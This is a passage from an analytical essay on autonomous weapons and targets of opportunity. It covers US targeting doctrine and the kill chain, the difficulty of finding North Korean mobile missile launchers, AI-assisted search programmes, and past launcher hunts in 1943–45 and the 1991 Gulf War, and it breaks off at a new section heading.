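# Autonomous weapons and targets of opportunity: the case of mobile missile launchers

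## What militaries mean by a target of opportunity

A target of opportunity is a target that a military force finds or selects too late to include in its plan of attack. The usual example is a mobile missile launcher, such as those of North Korea. These vehicles carry, raise and fire missiles. They are valuable targets that spend most of their time hidden, and an attacker who catches one in the open may have only minutes to act. That shortage of time raises the question of whether commanders should let an unmanned weapon choose and strike a launcher without a human deciding on that particular strike. The answer depends on which decisions humans make now, and when in the attack they make them.

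Suppose an armed drone is watching a road junction for a supply convoy. Its remote crew notice a long vehicle with many axles under some trees two kilometres away. It may be a missile launcher, a mobile crane or a timber lorry. Nobody planned to attack anything there today.

The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official guidance on targeting for US forces, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for attack or some other action. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, such as data. Its importance depends on how its loss would serve the commander's objectives. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* likewise states that no potential target matters "merely because it exists". A timber lorry that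 does nothing for the enemy is therefore not a target, however clearly the crew can see it.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

An American air campaign runs on a daily schedule, the air tasking order, which tells each unit what to attack and when. An order usually covers 24 hours, and staffs need 72 to 96 hours to prepare it, so at any moment about five orders are between first guidance and final assessment. Deliberate targeting covers attacks that planners have time to write into an order. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity and changes to planned targets that come up after the order has gone out.

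This distinction depends on whether the force identified the target before or after it closed the plan. The U.S. Air Force warns against confusing it with the distinction between fixed and mobile targets. Planners can put a mobile launcher on the next day's order if they know which shelter it is kept in. A bridge can become a target of opportunity in an afternoon if an enemy column turns towards it and nobody had considered attacking it.

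Doctrine divides each category in two, which gives four kinds of target. A launcher can be any of them.

| Kind of target | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled (deliberate) | The force knows the target and has set a time for the attack | Aircraft will strike a shelter that holds launchers at 04:00 |
| On-call (deliberate) | The force has planned the attack but left the time open | Planners expect launchers to leave a certain tunnel, and aircraft wait nearby with the attack worked out |
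| Unplanned (dynamic) | The force knows of the target but has no attack on it in the current plan | A launcher on the target list, which planners did not expect to find today, drives into view |
| Unanticipated (dynamic) | The force did not know of the target or did not expect it there | A launcher turns up in a district where intelligence staff had recorded none |

On-call and unplanned targets differ less than the table suggests, because forces plan on-call attacks by the deliberate procedure but normally carry them out by the dynamic one. The vehicle under the trees is a target of opportunity because the crew were looking for a convoy. It would be an on-call target if the commander had stationed the drone over that road to wait for launchers.

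The term "unanticipated" is even less clearly defined. The Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* says the manuals never make clear what the word covers, for instance whether it means only targets missing from the commander's list of priorities. The definition matters because staff have normally studied an unplanned target, which is already on a list, but nobody has studied an unanticipated one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore call for an unanticipated target to be evaluated before anyone decides whether and when to attack it.

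The vocabulary is fairly recent. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002) still sorted targets into "planned" and "immediate", and divided immediate targets into unplanned and unanticipated ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) replaced "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic", and made "targets of opportunity" the name for the targets that dynamic targeting handles. The substance hardly changed, since both documents describe targets "identified too late, or not selected for action in time" for the normal process. But the new adjectives describe how the staff works rather than the target itself, which fits better with the point that the same launcher can fall into either category.

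By the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed "unplanned" to "unscheduled" and explained why a known target might be outside the plan. Either nobody nominated it, it was nominated but left off the final list, or planners did not expect to be able to reach it in that cycle. The Air Force and the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) still use "unplanned". The 2018 edition appears to be the newest one publicly available. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of manuals in force in March 2025, includes the targeting manual but limits web access to holders of a military identity card, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wording has changed again. They also cannot read the detailed procedures, because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the manual that the four services share, has restricted distribution.

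### Urgent targets and valuable targets

Military writers attach several other labels to launchers, and a newcomer can easily take them for synonyms.

A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, has ruled so dangerous or valuable that the force will divert sensors and weapons from other work to attack it. Only that commander can apply the label. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe such targets as "normally known but not located". Their example is mobile ballistic missiles, which the staff know the enemy has but have not located. U.S. Joint Forces Command also included loaded launchers among its examples.

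A high-value target is one that the enemy commander needs to carry out their plan. A high-payoff target is one whose loss would greatly help the attacker's plan. Staffs choose high-payoff targets from the list of high-value targets, and time-sensitive targets are usually high-payoff targets as well.

All these labels may fit the vehicle under the trees. It could be a loaded launcher that the enemy means to fire at a port where reinforcements are landing. It would be high-value because the enemy commander needs it, and high-payoff because destroying it would help protect a port the defenders need. It would be time-sensitive if the joint force commander had already declared loaded launchers to be so, and a target of opportunity if nobody had planned to attack it that day. If the same launcher were in a shelter that aircraft were due to strike at dawn, it would no longer be a target of opportunity.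 It would keep the other labels, including time-sensitive, since a force may attack time-sensitive targets by either procedure. If the reinforcements moved to a different port, the enemy's plan may still depend on the launcher, but destroying it would no longer gain the defenders much, so it would be high-value without being high-payoff. A launcher whose owner has run out of missiles might be only a target of opportunity.

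In practice, people use the labels loosely. The U.S. Air Force notes that commanders have classed some targets as time-sensitive that are important but not urgent, such as an enemy headquarters, and warns that this confusion can distort decisions about whether and how to strike. Doctrine writers have introduced a separate term, "critical target", to reduce the problem. With launchers, the risk may instead be that commanders treat all of them as urgent because some are extremely urgent.

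### The kill chain and the people in it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six steps for dealing with a target of opportunity: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call this sequence the kill chain. The steps can overlap, and for the most fleeting targets, all the steps up to the strike may have to take place within minutes.

The drone's crew complete the first step, find, when they decide that the shape under the trees is worth evaluating. It is then an "emerging target". Someone now has to weigh the commander's priorities, because the drone cannot watch the junction and the trees equally well. If launchers are on the time-sensitive list, this decision is quick. If not, staff in the air operations centre, or the air commander, may have to decide whether a possible launcher matters more than a convoy. The find step need not lead to an attack. Staff can pass the vehicle to the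 planners for another day, keep watching because they cannot tell what it is, or drop it. They may also enter it on the no-strike list, which covers what the force must not attack.

To fix the target, the crew and analysts establish where the vehicle is, how long it is likely to stay exposed, and what it is. Doctrine calls the last part positive identification, which is based on observed characteristics such as what a trained eye recognises, what the vehicle emits by radio or radar, or whether it answers a friend-or-foe signal. The U.S. Air Force separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of object it is; and, where possible, its intent. For the vehicle under the trees, that means establishing that it belongs to the enemy, that it is a launcher and not a crane, and, if possible, whether it is preparing to fire or leaving for repairs.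 A sensor can supply much of the evidence for the first two levels, but people infer intent from how the vehicle moves and what else is going on.

Tracking means keeping the vehicle in view or under some sensor. If the crew lose it in a tunnel, they go back to the fix step and possibly to the beginning, since a long vehicle that comes out at the far end may not be the one that went in. After an attack, analysts can also run recorded images backwards to follow a vehicle to the base it came from, which may be a better target.

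Staff make most of the judgments in the fourth step, which doctrine calls "target". They check that attacking the vehicle would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war, and they check the vehicle against the restricted and no-strike lists. They also apply the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when and within what limits a force may fight. These rules reflect national policy as well as law, so a government can forbid a strike that the law would permit. Staff then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. The estimate is harder for a launcher because its missile may carry a chemical, biological or nuclear warhead, and staff must then consider what a hit could release.

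Where a strike may harm civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that neither "a mechanistic or numeric process" nor the casualty estimate may alone settle whether to authorise it or send the decision upwards. This matters a good deal for any plan to automate the step. If the expected harm exceeds the limits set for the theatre, the secretary of defense or the president decides. One of their examples is a ballistic missile site that is urgent enough to be time-sensitive but, because of the likely harm around it, too sensitive for the local commander to approve.

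Somebody must then give permission to fire. For attacks in the daily order, the order itself normally gives the crews permission. For a target that nobody listed before take-off, the crew may need clearance from a controller in an airborne command aircraft or on the ground. The air commander can delegate the authority to the director of the operations centre, to an officer below the director, or in some cases to the aircrew, who must meet set criteria before they release a weapon. The U.S. Air Force wants this authority to belong to whoever has the best information about the situation and can communicate directly with the weapon's operators.

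In the engage step, the crew receive the order, confirm that the vehicle is hostile, and strike. Identification continues during the attack in case a bus pulls up beside the trees. The next step is to assess whether the weapon hit and whether the launcher can still function. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack.

This is a long chain for a target that may be gone in ten minutes, and doctrine already allows for shortening it. When the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, with much less coordination before the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a single platform may carry out every step, from finding the target to assessing the strike. The U.S. Air Force gives the armed remotely piloted aircraft as an example. A crew still judges what the aircraft's sensors show and fires only with authority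 to do so.

### Freedom within rules set beforehand

In doctrine, "opportunity" describes only how a target relates to the plan. It does not imply a crew that roams about and attacks whatever looks worthwhile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of intelligence for targets of opportunity as for planned ones, although they concede that staff may know a target in less detail when the attack begins. They also expect nearly every target, except unanticipated ones, to have come from earlier deliberate planning. The U.S. Army treats targets of opportunity mainly as a nuisance that good planning should keep from derailing an operation.

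Commanders are advised to make as many decisions as possible before a time-sensitive target appears. The commander states in advance which targets qualify, who may approve an attack on them, and how much risk to civilians and friendly troops is acceptable. The acceptable risk varies with the war. In a major campaign, a commander may accept more risk to hit an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly, whereas in a limited operation an attack on the same target might have to wait for slower, more careful coordination.

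A commander can therefore decide a great deal while the launcher is still in its tunnel, but nobody can determine in advance whether a vehicle found later is a launcher, who will be near it, or whether destroying it will still serve the plan. At present the crew and the staff answer those questions when the vehicle is found, in whatever time they have. An autonomous weapon, one that after activation can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, would have to answer them using its own sensors or strike without an answer. It would fire under permission that someone gave earlier for a type of target within a certain area. Is that permission enough to replace a decision about the particular vehicle?

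## Mobile missile launchers and why North Korea's are hard to find

The time available to decide whether to attack a launcher depends on what the launcher is doing when a sensor detects it. A launcher in a tunnel may stay there for weeks. One with its missile raised may be minutes from firing, and it may be miles away ten minutes after it drives off.

### From the shelter to the firing point and back

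A launcher is a heavy vehicle with a cradle or a set of tubes on its back and hydraulic arms to raise them. It seldom works alone. In *Countering Mobile Missiles*, Kemp describes such weapons as systems with command, supply and maintenance parts. In the field, these can include a command truck, escorts, a crane with spare missiles and, for some missiles, fuel tankers. A searcher who cannot pick out the launcher may still notice the vehicles around it.

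A mobile launcher's operating cycle starts in a shelter, which in North Korea is often a tunnel. Satellites cannot photograph the launcher inside, but they can photograph the tunnel mouth, tyre marks and nearby workshops. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that ground sensors left near such sites can identify vehicles, and in some cases their cargo, by vibration and sound.

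Once the launcher drives out, cameras can see it by day in clear weather, and radar can also see it at night and through cloud. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes two radar methods. Moving-target radar measures the slight change in frequency that a moving vehicle gives to the returning pulse, which distinguishes the vehicle from the stationary ground. Synthetic aperture radar uses the radar's own motion to imitate a very large antenna and produce a picture. If the launcher stops, moving-target radar can no longer detect it. The picture can still show it, but a person or software must then distinguish it from every other parked vehicle of that length.

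Crews do not have to drive straight to the firing point. In 1991, Iraqi crews with Soviet-designed Scud missiles waited in pens built beside the roads, drove along dry valleys and transmitted as little as possible, according to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea* (2017).

At the firing point, the crew steady the vehicle on jacks, set up the guidance, run their checks and raise the missile. The launcher is easiest to identify at this stage because few other vehicles look like it with its missile upright. When the missile is fired, infrared satellites detect its exhaust, which reveals the launcher's location and leaves little doubt about what it is. It is then too late to stop that missile by attacking the launcher, but an attack could still prevent the next launch. The crew lower the cradle and drive to a shelter or a reloading point, where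 they have to stay still again while a crane lifts a new missile into place.

How long a launcher stops to fire depends on the crew's training as well as the machinery. The Iraqi crews cut their set-up time from two hours to half an hour. They drove away six minutes after firing, although the attackers had expected them to need thirty. A stop that should have lasted two and a half hours could therefore last 36 minutes.

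### Liquid and solid fuel

A liquid-fuelled missile burns a fuel with an oxidiser and carries the two in separate tanks. The chemicals are usually toxic, and the oxidiser corrodes metal, so crews have traditionally filled the tanks shortly before launch, which takes time and gathers tankers around the launcher. A solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory with fuel and oxidiser already mixed and set inside the motor. Its crew do not need tankers, but they still have to park, raise the missile and prepare its guidance.

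Liquid-fuelled missiles don't always need much longer in the open than solid-fuelled ones. Crews can fill some of them inside a tunnel and drive them out already fuelled, and a manufacturer can seal the liquid propellants in at the factory. Iraq's Scuds burned liquid fuel, yet their crews cut the set-up time to half an hour. An attacker therefore can't count on an older missile standing in the open for hours. Solid fuel makes short stops normal, without special skill or a fuelling site.

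### Why the launcher is worth more than its missile

A mobile launcher can be reloaded after it fires a missile. *Scud War, Round Three* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992) reports that before the 1991 war, American planners credited Iraq with 600 missiles, 28 fixed launchers and 36 mobile ones, or about nine missiles per launcher. The planners' figures turned out to be too low, but UN inspectors after the war also found more missiles than launch vehicles, 62 to 19. At ratios like these, destroying one launcher may leave several missiles with nothing to fire them.

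How many missiles the enemy can no longer use after losing a launcher depends on whether it is short of launchers or missiles. If it has spare launchers, they can fire the stored missiles instead. North Korea's newest short-range launcher carries five missiles at once, so if it is destroyed before firing, North Korea loses five missiles even if it never planned to reload the launcher. North Korea seems to have more launchers for intercontinental missiles than missiles ready to put on them, and a strike on an empty launcher would achieve much less than the attacker hoped.

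### How fast the search area grows

After the 1991 war the Pentagon admitted its frustration with a weapon that could move five miles from its launch site in ten minutes. Five miles in ten minutes is half a mile a minute, or 30 miles an hour. If nobody knows which way the launcher went, it may be anywhere in a circle whose radius is speed multiplied by time:

area = π × (speed × time)²

After ten minutes, the radius is 5 miles and the area is about 78 square miles. After thirty minutes, the radius is 15 miles and the area is about 707 square miles. Tripling the delay multiplies the area by nine, because the area grows with the square of the time.

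The same calculation applies to gaps between satellite passes. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors were making mobile missiles easier to track. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that they assumed satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping in between. Commercial imaging satellites pass less often. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Planet's 21 SkySat satellites average six visits a day, and the company plans to raise that to as many as 30 visits.

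| Time unobserved | Where such a gap comes from | Farthest the launcher can get | Area it may be in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | The Pentagon's example | 5 miles | 78 square miles |
| 24 minutes | The satellite passes that Lieber and Press assumed | 12 miles | 452 square miles |
| 30 minutes | Three times the Pentagon's example | 15 miles | 707 square miles |
| 48 minutes | 30 evenly spaced visits a day | 24 miles | 1,810 square miles |
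| 4 hours | Six evenly spaced visits a day | 120 miles | 45,200 square miles |

North Korea covers about 46,500 square miles, so after four hours the circle where a launcher could be is nearly as large as the country. Clouds and darkness lengthen the gaps between camera observations. Fetter and Sankaran write that, on average, a camera satellite could see the ground for only about 30% of all hours over land.

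Launcher crews can also use the gap between satellite passes, because satellites follow predictable orbits. A crew that knows the next pass is 24 minutes away can drive up to 12 miles from one tunnel to another without being photographed. Searchers then have no circle to search, because they do not know that the launcher has moved.

A plain circle still exaggerates the problem, because launchers do not drive in straight lines across mountains. Suppose four unbranching roads lead away from a firing point. After ten minutes the launcher is somewhere on 20 miles of road, and after thirty minutes it is somewhere on 60 miles. The length of road to search has tripled, while the area of the circle has grown ninefold. Junctions add more road to search, but bends reduce how far the launcher can get from the firing point. If 15 miles of winding mountain road take it only 8 miles away in a straight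 line, the circle shrinks from 707 square miles to about 200. A very heavy launcher also has to avoid weak bridges, tight corners and soft ground.

Knowing where the shelters are helps the searcher most. If only three tunnels within a launcher's reach are big enough to hold it, watching their entrances may be quicker than searching the roads between them. This depends largely on whether the list of tunnels is complete and how many entrances each one has. Once a launcher is inside, the attacker may know exactly where it is but still need a different weapon, one that can collapse the entrance, and may have to schedule the strike for a later day.

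### North Korea's force in 2026

North Korea keeps most of its missiles on land vehicles. Its intercontinental missiles have moved from liquid to solid fuel within a few years. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) recounts that the Hwasong-15 and the larger Hwasong-17 burn liquid fuel, while the Hwasong-18, first launched in April 2023, burns solid fuel. The solid-fuel Hwasong-19 followed in October 2024 on an 11-axle vehicle. South Korea's military had expected 12 axles, according to Yang's *'North Korea's TEL Wheel Count' Military Estimate Missed the Mark*, so even the vehicle's size was uncertain until state media published photographs. Arms Control Today's *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles* describes another solid-fuel missile, the Hwasong-20, on a similar 11-axle launcher.

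Most of the recent growth is in short-range weapons aimed at South Korea. The KN-25, somewhere between a large artillery rocket and a ballistic missile, has flown about 400 km in tests. In February 2026 Kim Jong Un inspected 50 new four-axle launchers for it, which state media said had taken two months to build. 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026) points out that together they can carry 250 missiles. Van Diepen (2026), in *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles*, reports that North Korea plans to multiply its capacity to build ballistic and cruise missiles by 2.5 in five years.

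North Korea keeps introducing new missiles and launchers. *North Korea Tests New Hwasong-11Ma Hypersonic Missile* (Newdick, 2026) describes a September test that also showed a new launcher, though Newdick doubts that the weapon is close to usable. *How North Korea’s newest ‘hypersonic’ missile could foil adversary defenses* (Panda, 2026) covers the October launch of another manoeuvring missile. *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) reports that North Korea has also fired missiles from warships this year and, by its own account, from submarines. Even a search that found every launcher on land would therefore miss part of the force.

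Nobody outside North Korea has a reliable count of its launchers. IBTimes UK's *North Korea May Possess 200 Missile Launchers* reports that the Korea Institute for Defence Analyses, a South Korean state think tank, put the total at about 200, nearly double the previous figure. That estimate, made before North Korea had tested its Musudan missile, assigned about half the launchers to Scuds, 50 to the medium-range Nodong and 50 to the Musudan. But Yang's *Has North Korea Increased the Number of Mobile Launchers?* says that South Korean and American intelligence had confirmed 108 launchers in 2017, and that experts thought the number had roughly doubled by about 2020. Since then, state media have shown far larger batches, including 250 launchers for a short-range missile at one ceremony in August 2024. North Korea would have several hundred launchers if these were added to the older counts and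 they all work.

Estimates of North Korea's intercontinental missile force differ widely. From photographs and parade footage, 38 North counted 17 to 21 launchers that might have been complete by February 2023 and another 27 under construction by May 2024. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said in May 2025 that North Korea had deployed "10 or fewer" intercontinental missiles. Both could be right. 38 North suggests that some of the vehicles may have been parade mock-ups or training items, that missile production may be slower than launcher production, or that the agency uses a strict definition of "deployed". The agency may also have better information.

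The six launchers that North Korea paraded in April 2012 were made in China, as Chinese bloggers noticed (Lewis, Hanham and Lee, 2014, *That Ain't My Truck*). According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), North Korea had bought only a few logging vehicles from China, which limited how many intercontinental missiles it could deploy until it learned to build large launchers itself. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korean truck plant exposed as missile launcher factory*, found that a plant Kim had described as mass-producing cargo trucks makes a modular launch vehicle for short-range nuclear missiles and rockets.

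Some launchers do not need ordinary roads. The medium-range Pukguksong-2, which North Korea first tested in 2017, rides on a tracked vehicle that can drive off-road, though such vehicles are slow and wear out quickly on long drives. In 2021 North Korea fired short-range missiles from a railway wagon. Trains are confined to lines that are easy to map, but a closed launch wagon looks like any other wagon until its roof opens.

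North Korea is mountainous and has few paved roads, which limits where wheeled launchers can go. The largest can probably use only a few routes, which would help a searcher who knew them. There are many more of the smaller four-axle vehicles, and they can use many more routes.

North Korea can also hide launchers in tunnels dug into its mountains. KETR (2018), an American public radio station, reported the discovery of the Sakkanmol base, about 85 miles from Seoul, which has barracks, repair buildings and tunnels for the missile trucks. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, count some 15 to 20 undeclared bases and support sites. One of them, Sinpung-dong, lies 27 km from the Chinese border and probably holds six to nine intercontinental missiles with their launchers. At another base, near Yongnim, CSIS traced a small bridge leading into a side valley with four tunnel entrances. Analysts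 found all of this in commercial satellite pictures, but it is harder to know which tunnel a launcher is in today, or whether it has left.

Even after finding a launcher, an attacker may not know what it carries. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites outside estimates of about 50 assembled nuclear warheads, and North Korea has far more missiles than that. A KN-25 launcher in the open is therefore more likely to hold conventional missiles than nuclear ones, but the two loads would look the same from the air.

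### South Korea's Kill Chain

South Korea plans to strike launchers before they fire. This plan, named Kill Chain after the American term for the steps of an attack, is one part of a larger defence. The other parts are intercepting missiles in flight and retaliating heavily against the North's leadership. When the plan took shape in the early 2010s, officials described a 30-minute timetable: one minute to detect a launcher, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike.

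After thirty minutes, a moving launcher could be anywhere within 707 square miles. The plan therefore works only if the launcher stays where it is or a sensor tracks it the whole time. If a crew took half an hour to set up, as Iraqi crews did, and a sensor detected the launcher as soon as it parked, the attacking weapon would arrive at about the time the missile launched. Even that timing is doubtful with solid-fuel missiles, which take less time to prepare.

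The human decision accounts for little of the delay in this timetable. Removing it would save three minutes out of thirty, while basing the weapon closer could save most of another 25. But if the weapon is already overhead, the decision could be the longest step. A loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles until a target appears, might reach the launcher in a minute, compared with three minutes for the decision. A launcher can drive a mile and a half in those three minutes. This doesn't matter if the drone can keep it in view, but the delay matters a great deal if the launcher reaches a tunnel or the missile is already upright. The time saved by removing the human therefore matters mainly in the last moments before the launcher fires or hides, or when the drone has lost contact with its operators.

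Detection has been a weak point for South Korea. In November 2023 it had no reconnaissance satellites of its own and relied on American ones, according to The Washington Times (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that Seoul had sometimes struggled to tell in real time what kind of missile the North had launched. Between December 2023 and November 2025 South Korea put five military satellites into orbit, four of them with radar, and its officials expected the satellites to observe a given place about every two hours. In two hours, a launcher traveling at 30 miles an hour could end up anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square miles, roughly a quarter of North Korea. The satellites can watch bases for unusual activity, but South Korea needs aircraft, drones and American help to follow a vehicle.

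### The American search programme

The United States has worked for at least a decade on software to search for launchers. Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016) described a $10 million project to train computers to pick out launcher-shaped objects in pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones. The computers would alert analysts to possible launchers and learn from the analysts' corrections.

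Two years later, the Reuters article *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018) reported on a larger effort, in which several classified programmes were using AI to look for signs of a coming launch and to help track and target launchers. The Pentagon wanted $83 million for one of them, more than triple the previous year's sum. The work included a pilot project on North Korea, and one official said that an early prototype for tracking launchers was already in testing. It searched for patterns and anomalies in data that included radar images taken through storms and foliage. Budget papers showed plans to extend it to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups.

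Stewart describes a search tool. The head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that an enemy could fool such systems, so people still had to review their conclusions. Some officials expected parts of the programme to be usable by the early 2020s.

Little has come out since. In early 2019 the Pentagon asked companies for ways to spot hidden launchers, and the winning ideas could have been demonstrated in flight within two years, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Wants Help To Spot — & Kill — Mobile Missiles*. The Pentagon said in its request that attacking missiles before launch would require sensors in space, SpaceNews reported. According to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Philadelphia research institute FPRI, the United States was becoming better able to attack other states' mobile nuclear forces. In 2023 Press wrote that "no one should be surprised" to read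 of AI searching for mobile nuclear weapons. No detection rate or false-alarm rate seems to have become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prototype led to anything that works. Software from 2018 is also a poor guide to what a system could do in 2026, although the tunnels and cloud that hide launchers have changed much less.

### Is hiding getting harder?

Press thinks mobile launchers are becoming easier to find, for several reasons. Drones, ground sensors and cyber spying now add to what satellites collect. Sensors cover more of the spectrum, and long-endurance aircraft outside enemy airspace can watch a site continuously, which reveals how a force normally behaves. Computers can then sort far more data than analysts could. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) also warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose mobile missiles. More recently, CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* used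 recent attacks on strategic forces to argue that China's mobile launchers are much less survivable than policymakers might expect. American officers have the same worry about their own vehicles. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats whether US Army and Marine launchers can survive under Chinese surveillance as an open question.

Cost used to be the easiest argument against tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran summarise a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a constellation of 21 large radar satellites, which would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build and could have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. Covering an area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each extra one. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated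 constellations and concluded that tracking launchers by radar would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

Small commercial radar satellites have since weakened that reply. The Finnish company ICEYE's satellites cost $5–10 million each. Each surveys about a hundredth of the area that one of the 21 large satellites in the 2007 design would have covered, so by that crude measure about 2,100 would match the whole design. A large military power could afford the $10–21 billion needed to build them, though launch and operation would add to that.

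The crews' ability to respond is a better reason for doubt. MacDonald's thesis found that cheap countermeasures, some of them already available, would defeat radar tracking. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) goes further, arguing that earlier studies assumed the launchers' owners would operate them badly, and that simple changes of routine would be enough to keep them safe today. North Korean crews have the tunnels for such routines, but it is hard to judge from outside whether they have the discipline and fuel.

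Disguise may work even better than hiding. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile carried inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that, even with the best satellite pictures, nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. North Korea has far fewer lorries to hide launchers among, but it now builds launchers in a truck factory.

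Press replies to sceptics that machine learning excels at finding faint patterns in noise and improves with more data. That is true where the sensor records some difference between a launcher and a lorry. If the two look alike from above, no amount of training on images will enable the software to tell them apart, and it has to rely on behaviour, such as a lorry leaving a guarded valley at night with an escort. A careful enemy can change its behaviour too, and Fetter and Sankaran note that it may save its best tricks for wartime, so the training data would not include them.

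Both camps are mostly arguing about counterforce, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are used. As Press says, the attacker then has to find nearly all of them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also points out that tracking one launcher is much easier than tracking every launcher at once. Suppose an enemy has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average the attacker finds 45, but the chance of finding all 50 is 0.9^50, or about half of one percent. Those odds are excellent for an army that wants to stop as many conventional missiles as possible, but very dangerous for a president hoping to disarm a nuclear state.

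## What past hunts for launchers achieved

The best-documented hunts for missile launchers were in north-west Europe in 1943–45, in Iraq in 1991, and in Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. In each, some step in the kill chain failed. An autonomous weapon might have caught any launchers that escaped while a crew had them in view and was waiting for permission to fire, but a faster decision would have changed very little if most escaped because nobody found them or because crews could not pick them out on the ground.

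### German V-weapons

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet packed with explosive, and crews usually launched it from a ramp. The V-2 was a large ballistic missile. In 1943 Allied aircraft began photographing V-1 launch sites in north-west France, recognisable by a building shaped like a ski. The Allies listed 96 sites and bombed them so heavily that the Germans used no more than two. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the newsletter writer secretaryrofdefenserock, draws on a 1996 study by Colonel Mark Kipphut, who credited this phase of the hunt with delaying the missile attacks by three to six months.

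The Germans then switched to small, camouflaged sites assembled largely from prefabricated buildings. The Allies identified more than 60 of these before the first V-1 flew in June 1944, and bombed them with little effect. In the summer of 1944 the Germans launched just over 80 weapons a day. V-2 crews also fired from small, well-hidden places. The Allies flew about 69,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against V-weapon targets, but the launches ended only when ground troops overran the sites. The V-2 hunt failed mainly at the find step. The Allies found many of the later V-1 sites, so the difficulty there seems to have been doing lasting damage to such small, simple targets.

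### Iraq in 1991

The next major hunt was for Iraq's mobile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, and its fullest record is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The survey concluded that American planners had misjudged how Iraq would fight. The planners seem to have expected Iraqi crews to fire first from fixed launchers, to need several hours for each mobile launch, and to make little use of decoys. Aircraft struck the fixed sites in western Iraq on the war's opening night, but Iraq never fired from them. Most of the mobile launchers had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990, and their crews began firing at Israel the night after those first strikes.

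Senior air commanders had not taken the Scud very seriously. Charles Horner, the general in charge of the air campaign, called it "a lousy weapon", and it was too inaccurate to hit most military targets. But Washington worried that Israel would join the war and split the American-led coalition. Once missiles fell on Israel, American forces came under "enormous pressure" to do something, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. They had no plan ready for finding mobile launchers.

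A test in late 1990, named Touted Gleem, had given them a warning. The Air Force flew three types of strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher. The crews had infrared sensors and the launcher's precise coordinates, and nobody was shooting at them, yet they reported that the launcher was "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat. They had a less than 50% chance of picking it out, according to secretaryrofdefenserock, who takes the figure from Kipphut. The coordinates had in effect completed the find step for the crews, but they failed at the next step, fix, because they could not match a position on the map to a vehicle on their screens.

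Aircrews had the same trouble finding launchers in the war. Early-warning satellites reported the launches, and strike aircraft patrolled the launch areas around the clock so that one of them could reach a firing point quickly. More than 80% of the launches took place at night. Patrolling crews saw a launch themselves on 42 occasions, a far better cue than most hunters get, but they could make out the target well enough to drop a weapon in only eight of those cases. The U.S. Air Force's analysts blamed the sensors. Even when an F-15E crew was told which square mile a missile had just left, it generally could not find the launcher.

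Some people blamed the tactics instead. Aircraft usually stayed above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas rather than over them, which the Israelis complained during the war was too cautious. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory board, later thought that an experienced F-15E crew had a "pretty good chance" if they knew the launcher's position to within a kilometre or two. Lower and bolder flying might have helped somewhat, but Touted Gleem suggests that caution was not the main problem, since those crews faced no danger and knew exactly where to look. The survey's analysts do not attribute the 34 failures to crews waiting for permission to fire.

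The hunt took up a lot of the air campaign. The survey counts about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's ballistic missile force. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or places where a launcher might be hiding, such as culverts and road bridges. About 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. Crews reported attacking mobile launchers in only about 215 strikes, or 15%. On roughly another thousand patrols, aircraft sent to hunt Scuds bombed something else.

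### Counting kills that did not happen

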